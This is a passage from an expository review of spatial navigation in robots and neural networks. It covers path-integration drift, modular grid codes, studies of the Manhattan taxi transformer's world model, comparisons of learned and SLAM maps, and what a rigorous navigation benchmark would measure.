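Suppose a robot misjudges each step by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 cm along each axis. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 100 cm along each axis after 10,000 steps. A constant error doesn't cancel, so a robot that overestimates every step by 0.1 cm is off by 1,000 cm after the same number of steps. A test that uses only random noise can therefore make a path integrator look more accurate than it is. A heading error of one degree also puts the robot about 1.7 m off course for every 100 m it travels.

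A landmark at a known location stops this growth. Suppose path integration estimates position with a spread of 100 cm, and a sighting of the landmark estimates it with a spread of 20 cm. The best combination weights each estimate by one over its squared spread. The sighting then gets 96% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a spread of 19.6 cm. If the robot passes a landmark every 100 steps, random errors add 10 cm of spread between sightings, and the constant bias adds 10 cm.

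Many path-integrating networks have no landmarks. In *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a network does better if its activity changes more slowly. They used a design close to the Stanford group's, with the same kind of centre-surround targets, but let each unit keep a fraction 1 − α of its previous activity at every step, which smooths out rapid fluctuations. With α = 1, no activity carries over in this way, and the network is an ordinary recurrent one.

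A little smoothing raised the average grid score, which was 0.334 in the ordinary network and higher for α between 0.6 and 1. It also reduced the position error on sample paths of 20 steps, from 5.50 cm in the ordinary network to 5.05 cm with α = 0.95. Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the speed signal, either independent from step to step or slowly varying. As the noise increased, errors rose sharply in both networks, but faster in the ordinary one.

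These results are weak evidence about drift because the paths were only 20 or 50 steps long. Random errors of 1 cm per step would add up to a spread of 7 cm after 50 steps. A network without landmarks also can't detect a constant bias in its speed signal, however smooth its activity is. Accuracy inside a familiar arena doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. In DeepMind's 2018 network, for example, the position estimate stopped following the animal beyond the wall.

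### Jumps in a modular code

In the corridor with modules of period 3 and period 4, an error of one in the first module turns (1, 3), the code for position 7, into (2, 3), the code for position 11. Path integration preserves the error, because each step to the right adds one to both remainders whether or not they are correct. After the next step to the right, the code is (0, 0), which stands for position 0, at the other end of the corridor.

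A circuit could catch some errors in estimated position by comparing each estimate with the previous one. If an animal was at position 6 and took one step to the right, it can't be at position 11, so the circuit could reject that estimate.

Extra modules can also help detect and correct errors. If a third module with period 5 covers the same twelve positions, the code for position 7 is (1, 3, 2). If the first module slips from 1 to 2, the code becomes (2, 3, 2), which stands for position 47. The corridor ends at 11, so there must be an error. The faulty code isn't enough to identify which module slipped, because positions 2, 7 and 11 each match two of the three remainders. Adding a fourth module with period 7 makes the faulty code (2, 3, 2, 0), and only position 7 matches three of the four remainders. This redundancy reduces the range the modules can cover from 420 positions to 12.

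This arithmetic shows what an ideal decoder could do, but it is unclear whether trained networks correct errors in this way. The network that formed several modules from shuffled journeys had no position output, so its tests could not measure how often its position estimate would jump.

### Places that look alike

A landmark helps only if the robot recognizes it correctly. A robot in front of one of two identical doors 10 m apart can rule out the other door if its position estimate is correct to within about 1 m. If drift has increased the estimate's standard deviation to 10 m, the wrong door is only one standard deviation away and about 61% as likely to be the match as the right door. Drift therefore makes false matches more likely, and a false match here would add an error of 10 m.

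One remedy is to keep both possible locations open until a later view distinguishes them. Gornet and Thomson's Minecraft network uses its memory of recent images in a similar way, which usually allowed it to tell two identical red rooms apart.

Compact maps make an agent more likely to confuse one place with another. *Bio-Inspired Hybrid Map* (2025) discusses this problem in topological maps, which record places and the links between them but not exact distances. These maps scale better than metric maps, which record exact positions, but may store too little detail to distinguish one landmark from another. The paper's design links small metric maps into a topological one. Learned maps are often compact too, and in the taxi model described below, the network can confuse places whose codes overlap.

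### Changes and gaps

How well a network adapts to changes in its surroundings depends partly on where it stores its map. Gornet and Thomson's network stored its map of a landscape in its connections, so a large change to the landscape would probably require more training. The blind agents stored what they learned about a house in their network activity, which can change at every step, but they lost it at the end of each trip.

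An engineer can delete a wall from an explicit map, but keeping a detailed map current takes a lot of computation. *AllDayNav* (2026) gives this as one reason long-running robots may do better with compact, searchable memories. According to *EDEN* (2025), which describes a navigation system inspired by grid cells, many learned agents that excel in their training mazes fail when the layout or surface textures are different.

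Simulators also leave things out. *GLST* (2026) lists three reasons why its robot did worse in reality than in simulation: the height maps it received represented complex obstacles poorly, its sensors were noisy and delayed, and the simulator did not model collisions with movable objects. A test that adds noise to the inputs would reveal only the second problem.

A network may guess what is in places that the agent has never observed. *Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction* (2025) tested whether such guesses help a simulated robot in a maze. With four goals and five trials per goal, the robot succeeded in 8 of 20 trials when it predicted the hidden parts of the map and in 4 of 20 when it didn't. Chance could easily produce that difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.3). A wrong guess could also send a robot into a dead end, so a reliable map needs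 to mark which parts are guesses. Many engineered maps do this by labelling unobserved squares as unknown.

### A model of Manhattan taxi routes

The best-known test of whether a learned map is coherent uses city streets instead of rooms. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan, represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can use every earlier item in its input. Here the input contained codes for the start and destination, followed by the moves so far, such as north or southwest, but never the taxi's current location.

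The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but programs generated the routes between them. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.

All three models did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and 96 to 99% of the routes they generated between new pairs of points were valid. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection in at least 91% of cases.

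Vafa and colleagues argue that such measures can hide serious faults, and illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. On this compression test, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The random-walk model did much better on the opposite test, which measures whether a model distinguishes different situations.

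The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

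Errors in the learned maps caused practical problems when the models had to handle detours. While a model generated a route, the researchers replaced some of its moves with random legal ones, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows how many routes were valid.

| Share of moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path model | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
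| Random-walk model | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The results with 1% of moves replaced are the most worrying. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 moves, so roughly a third of routes would contain a detour at that rate, and roughly a third failed. The shortest-path model seems to have been almost unable to recover from a single unexpected turn. The random-walk model was far more robust, although it succeeded only 51% of the time when the researchers replaced 75% of its moves with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

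### What later work found in the taxi model

Some of the random-walk model's weakness came from too little training. The original study made only one pass through the data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer for six passes, and it produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% random detours. The figure rose to 95% when the model was also trained to predict its next latent state from the current one and the next move.

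Training a model to predict eight moves ahead also raised it to 95%, but left the compression score at 0.64, about the same as the standard model's 0.65. The compression test is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a model handles detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports that robustness improved after training on several future moves, but it replaced only 1% of moves.

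Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged the original diagnosis in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026). They examined the random-walk model's internals and concluded that it has a good map but sometimes fails to track its position on it.

To find the map, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over many visits to each intersection and called the average that intersection's signature. On new rides, the signature closest to the model's activity was the correct one at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. The researchers then tested whether the model used these signatures. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the signature of its actual intersection with that of another, from which a different move would reach the destination. The model chose that different move in 93% of 200 scenes. It never chose it without the swap, and chose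 it in 8% of scenes when the researchers used a random intersection's signature instead.

This kind of intervention, which the study of blind agents lacked, gives strong evidence that the model acts on its map. The evidence about streets is weaker. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's signature and gave the model a move, the signature of the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets. A trained probe found the correct next intersection in 89.2% of cases. Beckmann and colleagues call the map highly faithful, which describes the intersections better than the streets between them.

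They attribute the failures to overlap between the signatures. The 4,516 signatures lie mostly in 244 of the model's 1,600 dimensions, so activity that represents one intersection partly represents others. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection becomes weak, and noise can make the signal for a wrong one stronger.

Many of these slips are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar signatures, so when the model mistakes one intersection for another, a move that is legal at one is usually legal at the other. The model also uses its recent positions, which helps it recover. Larger slips lead to illegal turns. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of test trips, which had a median length of 32 moves, whereas training rides typically began nine moves from their destination.

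To test this explanation, they strengthened the correct intersection's signature after every move. The share of ordinary trips with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and the success rate in their detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The model's losing track of its location thus explains most of the illegal turns on ordinary trips, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed with this help.

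These findings weaken the claim that the random-walk model's map was incoherent. The compression test seems to have measured something other than coherence, because both routes led to the correct intersection signature in all 146 pairs that the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. But a passenger would still be stuck if the model chose an impossible turn, so the diagnosis matters mainly for deciding how to fix the model. The fix should focus on keeping track of position, for instance by training on longer trips.

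### How exploration affects the map

The problem was worse in the shortest-path model, where Beckmann and colleagues found clear signatures for only 12.7% of intersections. This model was smaller than the random-walk model, so it is better compared with the model trained on altered shortest routes, which was the same size.

| Training routes | Intersections identified | Next intersection found | Detour trips completed |
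|---|---|---|---|
| Altered shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The random-walk data contained almost three times as many moves, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Random walks also constantly show what happens after a wrong turn, which efficient routes rarely do. This fits Shilova and colleagues' finding that agents that explored more had better-organized latent states than those that often sought the reward.

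However, random movement isn't always the best way to explore. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) tested agents built on foundation models (large models trained on broad data) exploring street maps. Structured strategies, such as heading for the nearest point of interest, gave slightly better and more stable results than random ones. A likely reason is that an agent with limited time can't wander for long, whereas the taxi model had 91 million walks to learn from. In both cases, the results may depend on how much of the map the agent covers, including places it would not visit on an efficient trip.

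Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that artificial agents should learn their maps by acting, as animals do, and rely less on data that others have selected. The taxi model is a partial counterexample. It learned its intersections from walks it did not choose, but the graph was fixed and free of noise, and a program supplied far more experience than a robot could gather.

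### Learned memories against explicit maps

*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation* (Yang, Frivik et al., 2025) compared the two approaches directly in simulation. Its robot had to cross mazes, fields of pillars, stairs and pits using one forward-facing depth camera. The robot's recurrent network had an added mechanism for combining views from different angles, while the other agent received an explicit local map and a record of its recent path. Both agents learned from reward.

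The agent with the learned memory reached the goal in 78.3% of trials, compared with 60.4% for the agent with the explicit map, even though the agent with the map had a 360-degree view. The gap grew with distance. With up to two minutes per trial, the agent with the learned memory succeeded in more than 70% of trials at distances up to 120 m, while the other agent's success rate fell below 60% at 40 m.

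However, the explicit approach was handicapped because it kept only about 20 m of the robot's path. Some dead-end corridors were about 30 m long, so the robot lost its record of having tried them. A SLAM system with a map of the whole maze would not have this problem. Both agents received the direction and distance to the goal from a separate localization system. The experiment therefore shows that a learned memory of obstacles can beat a short explicit one, but it did not test whether a network can keep track of its own position.

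Yang and colleagues then put their network on a real robot with wheeled legs. In an office with some passages blocked, it backed out of two dead ends and reached the goal, while a version with a standard LSTM kept looping between them. It also reached goals more than 70 m away outdoors. The researchers reported no success rates for these demonstrations, and the robot used a laser scanner to find its position. They expect that navigating over kilometres or hours would require an addition such as a global map.

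Two other groups trained networks to estimate a robot's position. *LoGoPlanner* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses colour and depth images to work out where the robot is and what surrounds it. (This Peng is not the lead author of the mouse study described earlier.) *World SLAM Model* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses colour images alone. Its network generates a short video of what the robot would see on the way to the goal, works out the camera movement that would produce it, and follows the first part of that movement. It then uses the new images to update its estimates of position and depth. It also revises its most recent estimates, which is a limited version of what SLAM software does.

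Both groups used the same simulated test, with 2,000 trips in homes and 2,000 in commercial buildings. The goal was a point fixed relative to the start, and a trip succeeded if the robot slowed or stopped within 1 m of it. The table, from Qin and colleagues, includes two learned planners, iPlanner and ViPlanner, that get the robot's position from an outside source.

| System | Source of the robot's position | Homes | Commercial buildings |
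|---|---|---|---|
| iPlanner | Supplied | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| ViPlanner | Supplied | 45.0% | 63.7% |
| LoGoPlanner | Learned from colour and depth images | 57.3% | 67.1% |
| World SLAM Model | Learned from colour images | 70.3% | 73.9% |

*LoGoPlanner* claims a 27.3% improvement over systems with perfect localization. This appears to be its relative gain over ViPlanner in homes, where the absolute gain was 12.3 percentage points. In commercial buildings, the absolute gain was only 3.4 points. Planners like iPlanner tend to use a single image or a short clip, so they may have performed worse because they kept no record of obstacles that had gone out of view. The results show that a network can estimate its position well enough to navigate in this test, but not that it beats SLAM, because no system in the table combined SLAM with a conventional planner.

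The table in the paper also gives a reason to be cautious about success rates in general. DD-PPO's developers described their agents in 2019 as near-perfect navigators, but on this test DD-PPO completed 0.4% of trips in homes and 5.3% in commercial buildings.

Qin and colleagues tested what the SLAM-like parts contributed. Without the depth estimates and the tracking of position from real images, the success rate fell by about 36 percentage points in both homes and commercial buildings (from 64.6% to 28.1% in homes). Correcting recent estimates added only 2.0 points in homes and 1.3 in commercial buildings, gains that could be due to chance even with 2,000 trips each. The network corrects estimates for at most its last 16 frames and never revises them after that. It has no loop closure, so this result doesn't measure how much a full correction would help on a long journey.

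Comparisons on real robots are scarcer. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) reports a 60.0% success rate for its own system, compared with 49.0% for StreamVLN and 53.0% for DualVLN, across meeting rooms, a laboratory, a hall, routes between areas, and outdoor routes. All the systems used the same robot, starting points, goals and time limits. The results are useful for comparing learned systems, but even the best one failed on two in five trips, and the comparison did not include a conventional SLAM system.

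### Choosing between learned, explicit and hybrid maps

The case for a learned map rests on memory, speed and flexibility. *LAMP* (2026) found, in simulated tests of maps that store the meaning of places, that a map made of separate nodes needed about 70 times as much memory as a learned one to reach a similar success rate. Yang and colleagues add that explicit mapping introduces delays, which matter on a fast robot. A network can also learn which details to remember for a task, so an engineer doesn't have to choose them in advance.

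Explicit maps have a better record than learned maps on accuracy and ease of diagnosis. *A Survey of Spatial Memory Representations for Efficient Robot Navigation* (2026) cites position errors of about 0.5 cm for one dense SLAM system on a standard set of indoor scenes, and about 5 cm for another. Explicit maps can need a lot of storage, however, reaching about 2 GB per million points if each point also includes a description of what is there. *VAMOS* (2025) describes conventional modular systems as the standard in complex real settings because they are reliable and easy to interpret. It reports that many earlier learned systems performed worse in those settings, though modular systems often need extensive retuning for each new robot.

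Most practical systems will probably combine neural networks with SLAM software. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how networks already help this software detect visual features, estimate depth and recognize when the robot has returned to a place it visited before. In these designs, the software still keeps an explicit map that an engineer can inspect.

A hybrid can also start from an existing map. In *Floor Plan-Guided Visual Navigation Incorporating Depth and Directional Cues* (2025), a learned system given a building's floor plan and the robot's true position completed over 90% of trips under some test settings. For estimating that position, tracking movement from the camera worked better than matching the robot's views to the plan. A good map and a good planner are of limited use to a robot that doesn't know where it is, as the taxi model also showed.

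### What a sufficient test would measure

A success rate combines all these faults into one number, so a convincing test would have to measure them separately. For drift, it would record the position error in centimetres over increasing distances without landmarks, and again after the robot returns to a familiar place. It would include slightly biased motion sensors as well as noisy ones. For false matches, it would place the robot in buildings with identical rooms and record how often the robot confuses them and how long it takes to recover.

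After exploring a building, the robot would also have to find routes between points it has never travelled between, with some doors closed and others newly open. The inherited-memory test for blind agents did not include such trips. Some goals should lie in unexplored areas, to check whether the robot treats its guesses about those areas as uncertain.

A fair comparison would give a learned system and a SLAM system the same sensors and information about position. If only one receives true coordinates, researchers can't credit a difference in success to the map. The test should also include an intervention like the one on the taxi model, in which researchers alter the stored position or remove a wall and check whether the route changes accordingly.

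The rules of *Embodied-Navigator* are a good example of how to count results. To succeed, the robot had to stop by itself within 1.5 m of the target. A trial counted as a failure if the operator had to take over for safety, and the researchers could repeat a trial only after confirming an unrelated equipment fault in the logs.

Demonstrating reliability requires many more trials than most robot studies run. A four-legged robot using a motion-trained network succeeded in nine of ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 55% and nearly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails on fewer than 1% of trips, researchers would need about 300 independent trips without a failure.
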